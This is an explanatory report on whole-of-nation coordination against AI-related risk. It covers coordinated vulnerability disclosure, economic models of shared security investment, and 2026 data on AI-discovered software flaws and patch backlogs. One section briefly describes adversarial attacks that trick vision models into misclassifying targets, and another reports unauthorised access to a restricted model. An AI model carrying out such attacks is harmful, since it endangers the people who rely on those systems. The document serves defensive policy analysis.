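# Whole-of-nation approaches to AI risk, and whether coordination across sectors can keep pace with vulnerabilities

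## What is a whole-of-nation approach to AI risk?

A whole-of-nation approach to AI risk is a plan that gives government, industry, researchers and the public defined roles in managing the risks of artificial intelligence. "Whole-of-society" means much the same. One reason for this approach is that no single body holds all the means of protection. AI developers know their models, software companies can repair their own products, intelligence agencies watch foreign attackers, and hospitals, banks and power companies run the systems that an attack would stop.

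These risks come from weaknesses that attackers can exploit. A software vulnerability is a weakness in ordinary computer code, such as a login page that accepts an empty password. Software vulnerabilities matter here because AI models now find them in large numbers, for both attackers and defenders. A model flaw is a weakness in a trained AI model. An attacker may mislead the model with a crafted picture or sentence, without breaking into any system.

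### Whole-of-government and whole-of-nation

Whole-of-government is the narrower term and covers only coordination among public agencies. *The Whole-of-Government Approach to Public Sector Reform* (Christensen and Lægreid, 2007) traces it to the "joined-up government" that Tony Blair's administration introduced in Britain in 1997, after two decades of reforms had split public services among many single-purpose bodies. The paper quotes a 2004 Australian definition in which agencies are "working across portfolio boundaries to achieve a shared goal". An example in AI policy is the Select Committee on AI, which the White House chartered in 2018 and described as a whole-of-government approach. The committee brings together the most senior research officials in the federal government.

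NSTAC (2018), a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications and national security, called for a "whole-of-nation approach" to cybersecurity. It wanted to make the internet safe for government and critical services by 2028, and it divided the work between the whole of government and the whole of industry and academia. A council under the president or vice president would set the aims. Companies and universities would do much of the inventing and have a formal say in the strategy.

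The two terms overlap. Christensen and Lægreid call whole-of-government an umbrella term that can include groups outside government. They also consider a more cynical view, that it is partly a buzzword, since hardly anyone would argue for less cooperation, and they knew of no hard evidence that it had given political leaders more capacity to act. Whole-of-nation plans deserve at least as much suspicion, because they have more members and fewer of those members take orders. NSTAC's description of governance offers a decent test of whether a plan is more than a slogan. The plan should state how it organises participants, who has authority to decide, what the objectives are, and how participants answer for missing them.

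### A flaw in a rural hospital's software

Critical infrastructure means the services a country depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. Energy grids, hospitals, cloud services and financial platforms rely on private management, as Help Net Security reported in *Cybersecurity planning keeps moving toward whole-of-society models*. A rural hospital may belong to a county or a charity instead of a company, but a federal security agency still does not install its software.

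Such a hospital might have two technicians and use an outside company's program to control its infusion pumps, the devices that feed drugs into a patient's vein. A researcher might discover that anyone on the hospital's network can change a dose without a password.

The next step should be coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix the flaw before telling the public, with an agreed date for publication. The researcher goes to the company first. If the company does not answer, a coordinator can step in. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for protecting federal networks and essential services, does this work. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers medical devices as well as ordinary computers. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that dates from 1988, divides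 the process into six phases in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. For the pumps, the phases are as follows.

| Phase | What happens to the pump flaw | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The researcher finds that the program asks for no password | Researcher |
| Reporting | The researcher writes up the flaw and sends it in | Researcher; the company or a coordinator receives it |
| Validation and prioritisation | Engineers reproduce the flaw and rank it against other reports | Company, coordinator |
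| Remediation | Engineers write and test a patch, or devise a workaround | Company; the researcher confirms that the fix works |
| Public awareness | An advisory describes the flaw and the remedy | Company, coordinator, researcher |
| Deployment | Technicians install the patch on the hospital's system | Hospital |

Announcing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers more than it helps hospitals, so the researcher and the company agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while engineers work on a patch. But someone else could find the same flaw, and CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party and each extension of the embargo. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner. CERT/CC gives no formula for how long an embargo should last and doubts that an optimal length exists.

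When the flaw becomes public, it should carry a CVE identifier, a reference number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. The company, CISA and the hospital's technicians can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish the matching records. Many of these organisations are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products; others are research groups, open-source projects and national response teams. The programme is voluntary and international. It does not prescribe a disclosure policy, and a CVE record does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw.

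Many companies still give outside researchers no clear way to report a flaw, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. In July 2026, CISA and partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain addressed this problem in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They recommend, among other measures, a "safe harbor", a promise that researchers who act in good faith will not face action under hacking laws.

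Suppose that CISA, the health department and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, share what they know, agree on how serious the flaw is, and issue one warning instead of three. This whole-of-government response could go perfectly and still leave the pumps unchanged. In CERT/CC's scheme, only the hospital acts in the last phase. This hospital has two technicians, a long list of other patches, and pumps that it cannot switch off while patients depend on them. CERT/CC treats most of the hospital's share as a separate discipline, vulnerability management, which begins after disclosure, so a country could run its disclosure system well and still have dangerous pumps.

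A whole-of-nation response would also assign roles to the people outside government on whom the repair depends. The company would be responsible for giving its customers a patch that two technicians can install in an evening. A larger hospital or a contractor would lend a third technician. If an AI developer's model had found the flaw, the developer would check the finding before passing it on, so that the company's engineers did not waste days on a false alarm. Nurses would practise setting doses by hand until the patch was in place. The plan would also have to name who pays for the third technician, or it would achieve little more than the joint warning.

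### Where the idea came from

In AI policy, whole-of-nation language was first used about competing for leadership in the technology. In December 2017 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, carried the commentary *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017), which urged the United States to match a Chinese plan that joined 15 central agencies with companies such as Baidu and Tencent. In May 2018 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, asked President Trump for a "whole of country" effort on AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Neither appeal mentioned AI's security flaws. In November 2018 NSTAC applied the term "whole-of-nation" to defending the internet rather than AI.

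The earliest use of the phrase for weaknesses in machine learning appears to be in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019), an article of 4 November 2019 by two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. They were answering a call for ideas from the heads of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The article opens with a fictional battle in which an American tank brigade uses a computer vision system to pick its targets. The enemy tricks the system into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire, and the brigade shoots at its own side, losing six soldiers and five tanks. A real friendly-fire incident, which did not involve AI, inspired the story.

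Waltzman and Szayna argued that the people who run a machine learning system know what they set it to learn but cannot be sure what it did learn. Nobody can remove that uncertainty completely, so attackers will keep trying to exploit it. Both criticized the Pentagon for setting up a team in 2017 to spread machine learning through its operations without telling it to look for deception by an adversary. They wanted the security world to extend to AI the practices it had developed for software: confidential reporting of flaws, friendly attackers who test systems before real ones do, and response teams modeled on CERT/CC and FIRST, the global forum that links such teams. Staff at those teams would need new skills, because an attacker can fool a model without breaking into anything. In one experiment, rotating a revolver in a picture made a vision system label it a mousetrap.

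Waltzman and Szayna wanted the private sector, academia and government to run a whole-of-nation effort as "equal partners", with NIST, the federal standards body, as a meeting place. NSTAC wanted the White House to lead. Equal partnership is easier for companies to accept, but it gives nobody the authority to order a slow vendor to move faster. Waltzman and Szayna seem to have recognized this problem, since they also asked for enforceable standards wherever public safety was at stake.

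A year later, *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reached a similar conclusion from technical evidence. Attacks on machine learning took few resources, every model was vulnerable to some of them, and defences kept failing. Managing the risk was therefore "too large a task for the technology community to handle alone". Lohn argued that policymakers, not engineers, had to decide where the country could accept the exposure, but did not propose a grand national structure.

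In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked how vulnerability disclosure would have to adapt to machine learning. Existing disclosure practices had developed over 40 years and had, in many cases, shortened the time between discovering a vulnerability and repairing it.

Waltzman, Szayna and Lohn worried about flaws in AI, but by 2026 the appeals were mostly about AI that finds flaws in other systems. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine for Estonia that includes the instruction "Mobilise the country". Its list of authors is a small example of the approach, since it includes officials from the justice ministry and the national cyber security centre as well as people from two banks, a software company and a university. In the United States, Leiserson (2026) asked Congress "to marshal our fellow Americans" against the coming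 wave of attacks in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, his testimony to two House subcommittees.

### Two meanings of "vulnerabilities outpacing capabilities"

That change of emphasis has left an ambiguity in the worry that vulnerabilities are outpacing capabilities. It depends whose capabilities one means.

One fear is that AI systems will gain weaknesses faster than they gain dependable usefulness. In 2019, Waltzman and Szayna wrote that without a whole-of-nation approach, the country would create "massive vulnerabilities that will dwarf the benefits of machine learning". As a claim about AI in general, this looks weaker now because AI systems have become useful for so much more. But whether the vulnerabilities outweigh the benefits is still the right question to ask before deploying a system for any particular use, and the answer may be not to deploy it. Lohn compares a system that recommends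 films, which few people have a reason to attack, with military systems that rich and determined adversaries will certainly attack. The risk also depends on the rest of the system around the model. A self-driving car whose camera misreads a stop sign may still stop if its laser sensors detect crossing traffic, so a weak model can be tolerable inside a well-designed system.

The capabilities may instead be the country's capacity to find, fix, contain and recover from weaknesses. In that case, the fear is that attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than hospitals, banks and agencies can repair them. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was "shrinking the window between vulnerability discovery and exploitation", in a statement that NCSC NZ published with *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security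 Agencies Call to Action*. Raieste and colleagues say the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation has fallen from months to days, and in some cases hours.

Those warnings describe how fast attackers can move, but the hospital's main concern is its exposure window, the time during which attackers can exploit a vulnerability it has not yet fixed. Suppose the hospital's technicians install a patch 45 days after the company publishes it. If attackers need 90 days from publication to develop an exploit, there is no exposure window. If they need three days, the window lasts 42 days, even though the technicians work just as fast. If attackers find the flaw before the company does, the window opens before a patch exists.

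The number of patches can itself be a problem. Suppose a hospital's two technicians can install ten patches a month between them. They will keep up if eight arrive each month. If AI tools help vendors find and fix more flaws, and 15 arrive instead, the backlog grows by five a month and reaches 60 after a year. Finding more flaws then makes the hospital's list longer without making its pumps safer, unless the technicians are good at choosing which ten patches to install.

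The main test of a whole-of-nation approach is how quickly flaws are repaired, because that is what coordination can change most directly. It can shorten the embargo, prioritise the worst flaws, or add staff at the hospital. Whether an AI system is dependable enough to use depends more on engineering and on the judgement of whoever deploys it. Both questions arise when a flaw has no patch. Lohn warned that developers often cannot patch a machine learning model as they would ordinary software. The exposure window for such a flaw may never close, however well everyone coordinates. The hospital can then put other safeguards around the model or stop using it.

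## Why can companies and agencies not manage the risk separately?

A company that improves its security pays the whole cost, while part of the benefit goes to others. Suppose ten companies build their products on the same free software library. A week of expert review would cost $5,000 and save each company $2,000 in expected losses (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability). The review is worth $20,000 to the ten together, but no company acting alone will spend $5,000 to save $2,000. Economists call the benefit to the other nine an externality. If one company pays for the review, the others can free ride, meaning they are protected without contributing.

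A cyberattack on one company can also harm its customers. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) examines what was then the most damaging cyberattack in history. The attack's effects spread from the directly hit companies to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more. A supplier that considered only its own losses when setting its security budget would have left out most of the damage.

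AI also makes it easy to create work for other people. Anyone can use a model to produce a bug report in minutes, but a volunteer may need hours to check whether the bug is real. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning that AI coding tools create review work for maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, while many projects lack reliable funding. Whoever finds the bugs can do the checking instead. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects.

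Government cannot simply take over managing AI risk. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) describes it as "playing catch-up" with the few companies where expertise in advanced AI is concentrated. Those companies have little commercial reason to manage the risks in the national interest.

### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

How much free riding matters depends on how separate efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian builds on Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work and uses a city under attack to explain the possibilities. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the sum of the builders' work, safety depends on total effort. If the wall is uneven and attackers climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

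Keeping a restricted AI model away from outsiders is a weakest-link problem, because strict controls elsewhere cannot make up for a single gap. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to the model that same day, in part because one of them was a contractor. In Varian's analysis, the member of a group with the least to gain from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, since nobody benefits from being more secure than the least secure member. When members' costs differ, a larger group is less safe because it is more likely to include somebody for whom security is very expensive.

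Finding a flaw in shared code is closer to a best-shot problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a news article from May 2026, describes a flaw that Mythos found in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates and run a fake bank website. One discovery was enough for the library's developers to write a patch, and more teams finding the same flaw would have added little. But installing the patch is a weakest-link problem again if one unpatched device lets attackers into a whole network.

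Checking the vulnerabilities that AI reports depends on total effort, because every hour of review shortens the queue. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people reviewed about 6,000. Varian shows that when efforts simply add up, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. That party stops too early, because it counts only its own benefit. Another party may also be able to do the work for less. For example, a bank with a lot to lose might review a library that the library's developers could review for half the price.

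Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, which seems to fit Varian's prediction. It has the models to do the scanning, and it says the projects it had already scanned support much of its own infrastructure and much of the internet. Self-interest can therefore lead companies to provide some shared protection, but there is no reason to expect them to provide enough.

Varian also adds an attacker to the model. If the ratio of cost to potential gain is lower for the defender than for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter attacks. If it is higher, the defender has to spend as much as it can and the attacks continue. The effect of cheaper AI tools therefore depends on which side's costs fall further, and the defender's costs include installing fixes.

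### Two firms on one network

In Varian's total-effort case, firms stop spending because somebody else does the work, but firms may also stop because nobody else does. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but accept transferred bags unchecked. The same reasoning applies to two firms with linked computer networks.

Each firm decides whether to buy protection at a cost of c. Without it, attackers have a probability p of breaching the firm directly. Protection removes that risk but not the risk of a breach through the other firm, which has probability q if the other firm is unprotected. A breach causes a loss of L, and a second breach adds no harm.

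This example uses Kunreuther and Heal's values of p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, but protection costs 90 instead of their 95. If firm B invests in protection, firm A faces only the direct danger, with an expected loss of pL, or 100, so it is worthwhile for A to pay 90 to avoid it.

A's protection is worth less if B does not invest. If A protects itself, it pays 90 and still faces an expected loss of qL, or 200, from B, for a total of 290. If A does not, it faces expected losses of 100 directly and (1 − p)qL, or 180, from B, for a total of 280. The loss from B is multiplied by (1 − p) because a breach from B matters only if A has not already suffered one. A therefore saves 10 by leaving itself unprotected.

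| Expected cost | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A 90, B 90 | A 290, B 100 |
| A does not invest | A 100, B 290 | A 280, B 280 |

In general, if B is protected, A invests when c is below pL. If B is unprotected, A compares c + qL with pL + (1 − p)qL and invests only when c is below p(1 − q)L, which is 80 here. A cost of 90 falls between the two limits, so both firms investing and neither firm investing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no firm gains by changing its decision alone. The firms can therefore each act sensibly and remain stuck at an expected cost of 280, although each would pay only 90 if both invested.

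### What a subsidy, a mandate or a promise changes

A subsidy of 11 would lower A's cost to 79, and A would invest whether or not B did. With A protected, B would invest at the full price of 90. Only one firm needs the money, and the combined expected cost falls from 560 to 180, including the subsidy. A fine of 11 for staying unprotected would work equally well, and neither firm would have to pay it if both invested.

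Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, extend this idea to larger groups. They look for the smallest set of firms whose decision to invest would lead all the others to invest too, and show that this set is also the cheapest to pay. A government with a small budget should look for that set before offering money to everyone.

A mandate moves both firms to the better outcome at once. When protection costs 90, neither firm would regret complying or want to stop once both have complied. A credible promise to invest could do the same without a regulator, because with these numbers A should invest if it thinks B is more likely than not to invest. An industry association can make such promises easier to believe by barring its members from dealing with firms that break the rules. In the airline case, members would refuse bags from airlines that do not screen them.

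Promises stop working if protection costs 150. Both firms would still prefer paying 150 each to losing 280 each, but each would do better by letting the other pay, since an unprotected firm with a protected partner expects to lose only 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Subsidising one firm no longer persuades the other, so the government must enforce a rule on both or pay both. It therefore needs a rough idea of what protection costs the firms before it chooses a remedy. The two technicians at a rural hospital may be willing to install a patch once they know the billing contractor will too. But if installing it means replacing the pumps, an agreement between the hospital and the contractor will not be enough.

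### Where the assumptions fail

The example needs some adjustment for computers. In a later version of the paper, Kunreuther and Heal note that q cannot exceed p on a computer network, because a machine must catch a virus before it can pass it on. If q is 0.05, the lower limit for two firms rises from 80 to 95, and both firms invest without help at a price of 90.

Computer networks usually have more than two members, and one infected machine can infect all the others. The lower limit for n firms is pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 63 with ten firms and to about 8 with fifty. With ten firms, the trap therefore returns at a price of 90, and it is harder to escape. Each firm will invest only if no more than two of the others are unprotected, so someone has to get seven firms to invest before the last three will do so unaided.

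The trap also depends on the assumption that a second breach does no extra harm. If every breach cost another 1,000, an unprotected firm with an unprotected partner would expect to lose 300. Investing alone would still cost 290, so the firm would invest. Heal and Kunreuther include a term for this extra harm in their general model. The assumption seems reasonable for an attack that shuts down a hospital, since a second attack that day cannot shut it down again, but less reasonable for thefts of different sets of records.

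Some protection works against both routes. A hospital that takes its pumps off the network entirely is safe from its contractor's mistakes as well as its own. With the original numbers, that isolation is worth 280 if the contractor is careless and 100 if the contractor is careful, so here a careless contractor makes protection more attractive. Heal and Kunreuther compare this with a fully effective vaccine. A hospital that can do without the connection has a good case for managing the risk separately, although it loses whatever the connection was for.

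Firms can also spend money on reducing their own losses. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* studies security games in which players divide their budgets between protection that others share and self-insurance, such as backups, that they do not share. If backups cut a firm's loss from 1,000 to 800, its expected direct loss falls to 80 and it will no longer pay 90 for protection. The backups make sense for the firm, but its partner is still exposed to whatever comes through the firm.

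*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) shows that firms can spend too much on security as well as too little. When some firms neglect security, others may spend more than is best for the group. The overall chance of infection can even end up below the ideal level, because the ideal also takes the cost of protection into account. Firms have another reason to overspend when attackers choose their targets, because stronger defences at one firm can send attackers elsewhere. A national total for security spending therefore reveals little, since large banks could be buying too much protection while rural hospitals buy too little.

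### Preparing for failures at AI companies

The same incentives affect preparation for an AI emergency. Leading developers publish frontier AI safety policies, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will require. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

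Mengesha argues that the benefits of readiness are spread widely, while the costs fall on whoever slows development, limits a product or keeps staff on standby. Competition also rewards speed. A company that commits to a precise trigger for action has less room to bargain with regulators and rivals, and the trigger may be wrong. False alarms damage trust, while missed ones let harm build up. Even a good warning system deteriorates without continued funding.

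Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contributed too little when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. The firms in Kunreuther and Heal's model have a similar problem, since each invests only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Mengesha therefore wants companies and agencies to share their response plans with one another before a crisis.

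Mengesha's argument about incentives gives good reason to expect too little spending on shared response, but Mengesha does not measure that spending or show how large the shortfall is. Anthropic's free scans are evidence that a developer will sometimes pay to protect others, but they are also a form of prevention and would not help a hospital that had already lost its systems.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) warns that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have the most power to make AI safe. If everyone is responsible for managing AI risk, a developer may find it easier to release a risky model and leave hospitals to pay for the precautions.

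### The case against central coordination

None of this proves that one central body should run the defence. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued in June 2026 that a federal clearinghouse to collect and pass on vulnerability reports would cause delay and groupthink and give industry opportunities to capture it. The group pointed to an earlier federal system for sharing threat data that had lost 65 percent of its participants since 2020. It prefers that AI developers give their tools directly to the many companies that know their own systems and have a strong interest in protecting them.

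The point about local knowledge is a good one, because a hospital's technicians know when they can safely switch off a pump and officials in Washington don't. The point about self-interest is weaker, because a company's interest in protecting its own network covers only its own losses, not those it passes on to others. The Internet Governance Project also favours common norms for disclosing flaws, so its alternative still includes coordination, but without a central government body.

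Duplicated work can also be useful. Suppose a reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 30 percent of the time. Two independent reviewers will both miss it only 9 percent of the time, so a coordinator who cuts the second review to save money makes the software less safe. But two teams using the same AI model may not be independent, because they may have the same blind spot. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) also shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable when people free ride on one another. If each reviewer relaxes and starts missing 60 percent of flaws, both will miss 36 percent, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss.

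Uniform rules can spread one mistake to every organization that follows them. If a regulator ordered every hospital to install a patch within three days and the patch made pumps fail, hospitals would have little time to warn each other. If they chose their own dates, the later ones would learn from the first failures, but they would be open to attack while they waited. Mengesha recommends "interoperability over uniformity", or procedures that work together without being identical, and would start with agreements within a country, within a sector or between two governments.

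Liability might reduce the need for this coordination. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that if firm A had to pay for the damage it passed on to B, it would invest whenever protection cost less than (p + q)L, or 300 in the original example. But a court would first have to establish where the breach began, which can be slow and expensive. CNAS (2026) proposes that legislators settle liability for AI incidents in advance, and would combine it with disclosure, insurance and government purchasing rules.

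Varian's results complicate the use of legal liability to manage risk. Holding liable the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost works well when safety depends on total effort. In a weakest-link system, a firm should pay only if it fell below a standard of care. Someone has to set that standard, so liability still requires a common rule, applied through the courts.

Insurance has a similar difficulty. An insurer that covers only A, and knows that B is unprotected, can justify a discount of only 80 for protection that costs 90. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and offer each a discount of 100, but it would then be acting as a central coordinator. Neither remedy does much for a free library that volunteers maintain. The volunteers have little money for a court to award and no insurance policy to discount. The ten companies that rely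 on the library would still have to agree on who pays for the $5,000 review.

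## Are vulnerabilities being found faster than they can be fixed?

In late 2026, vulnerabilities in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, are being found faster than they can be fixed. The number of unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Large companies that repair their own code seem to be coping better. The best data on the hospitals and banks that have to install the patches come from 2025, before the strongest bug-finding models existed.

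No single number settles the question, because each of the usual measures leaves something out.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | How many flaws people and AI tools report | Whether the flaws are real, new or dangerous |
| Share confirmed | How many reports survive a check | Reports that nobody has checked |
| Time to exploit | How soon attackers use a flaw | The great majority of flaws, which attackers never use |
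| Time to remediation | How soon organisations fix a flaw | Flaws that have no patch |
| Unfixed backlog | How much work is waiting | How dangerous the waiting flaws are |
| Actual harm | Breaches, losses and stoppages | Attacks that nobody has noticed |

### Attackers and patches in 2025

Each year the telecoms company Verizon reports on data breaches from the year before. In its 2026 report, exploiting a vulnerability overtook using stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). This does not prove that exploitation became more frequent, because a fall in the use of stolen credentials could also have changed the ranking. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reported that Verizon's researchers blamed organisations' failure to keep up with patches more than attackers' use of AI.

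The average time organisations took to resolve a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, though CIS's *Security Stagflation* calls this average a mean and other accounts call it a median. The typical organisation also faced about 50 percent more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, so technicians may have worked just as fast on a longer list. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion remediation records, which *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes as covering CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws, and other flaws probably wait longer.

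Meanwhile, attackers became faster. Google's threat intelligence group measured an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and estimated −7 days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began before a patch came out. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) takes this as a sign that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

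A negative average time from patch to exploitation doesn't show that most flaws are exploited before they are patched. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs, the mean is −7 days, even though three of the four patches came out before the attacks. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, bases the metrics in its annual report on its own investigations of targeted attacks, which probably involve more skilled attackers than most organisations face (Mandiant, 2026).

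The figures of −7 and 43 days describe different flaws at different organisations, so the 50-day difference between them does not measure how long organisations are exposed. Suppose attackers exploit a remote-access product a week before its patch. A hospital that does not own that product takes 43 days to patch its records system, and attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw there. Subtraction gives 50 days of exposure, but the hospital had none because it patched the flaw before attackers could exploit it. Calculating a real exposure window requires the exploitation and patch dates for the same flaw at the same organisation.

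Neither report can show what Mythos changed, because Verizon's incidents end in October 2025 and Mandiant's investigations in December 2025, months before Anthropic announced the model. Time to exploit had also already fallen by 2024, accounting for 64 days of the total 70-day drop.

### What Mythos and Project Glasswing found

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and others, offering Mythos to defenders instead of releasing it to everyone. About 50 partners had access at first, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

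Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. In October, Anthropic said the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot see how many of these flaws the partners fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly.

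Repair figures are available for a few companies. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the customers working on their own code. In November Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a Qualys count in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A well-staffed vendor can evidently fix many flaws, but these figures don't show how many remain, so nobody can say whether the companies are keeping up.

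The evidence is better for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models find there. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
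| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers received about 150 reports a week from Anthropic during that period and produced about 23 patches a week.

The comparison is rough. Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers also received 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of the 4,458 flaws will never need a patch. A flaw counts as "patched" once maintainers release a fix, even if users haven't installed it.

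Many confirmed flaws are also still waiting to be reported because Anthropic and its partners lack the capacity to report them. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent.

### How good are the findings?

The 94.2 percent applies only to candidates that the firms reviewed, and nobody knows how many of the other 31,590 are real. The figure also includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach that part of the code.

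The confirmation rate has risen from 91.4 percent in August, when the firms had confirmed 4,576 of 5,008, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 while reviews rose by only 1,368, which is possible only if earlier results were also revised or removed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those changes.

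A real flaw may still be minor. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved one of those ratings. The results were worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings and ended up with one low-severity flaw, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) recounts. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, the project rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Results from one project are weak evidence about the average, especially when so many people have already examined its code.

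Of the flaws Glasswing has reported to maintainers, 12 percent have been fixed. That is low, but it is a fairer measure than the one used by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and calls Glasswing's record "a staggering failure", citing 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. KIberblick traced the 217 to a status label in Anthropic's public ledger and found that these fixes are only part of the 629. The 37,966 findings also include tens of thousands of candidates that nobody has sent to maintainers, who can't be faulted for leaving them unfixed.

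The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious for a different reason. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's explanation was partly that most of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained. That was reasonable in May but is less so now, because the company acknowledged in November that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the deadline without publication. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can check the details against it once they are published.

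### How a backlog grows

Faster repairs may not be enough if reports of new flaws increase even faster. Suppose maintainers receive 100 reports a week and fix 80 flaws. The backlog grows by 20 a week, or 1,040 a year. If AI raises the numbers to 200 reports and 120 fixes, the maintainers fix 50 percent more flaws, but the backlog grows four times as fast, by 80 a week or 4,160 a year.

Reports also wait longer as the backlog grows. If maintainers start with no backlog and handle reports in order, a report that arrives at the end of the first year waits 13 weeks in the first case (1,040 divided by 80) and about 35 weeks in the second (4,160 divided by 120).

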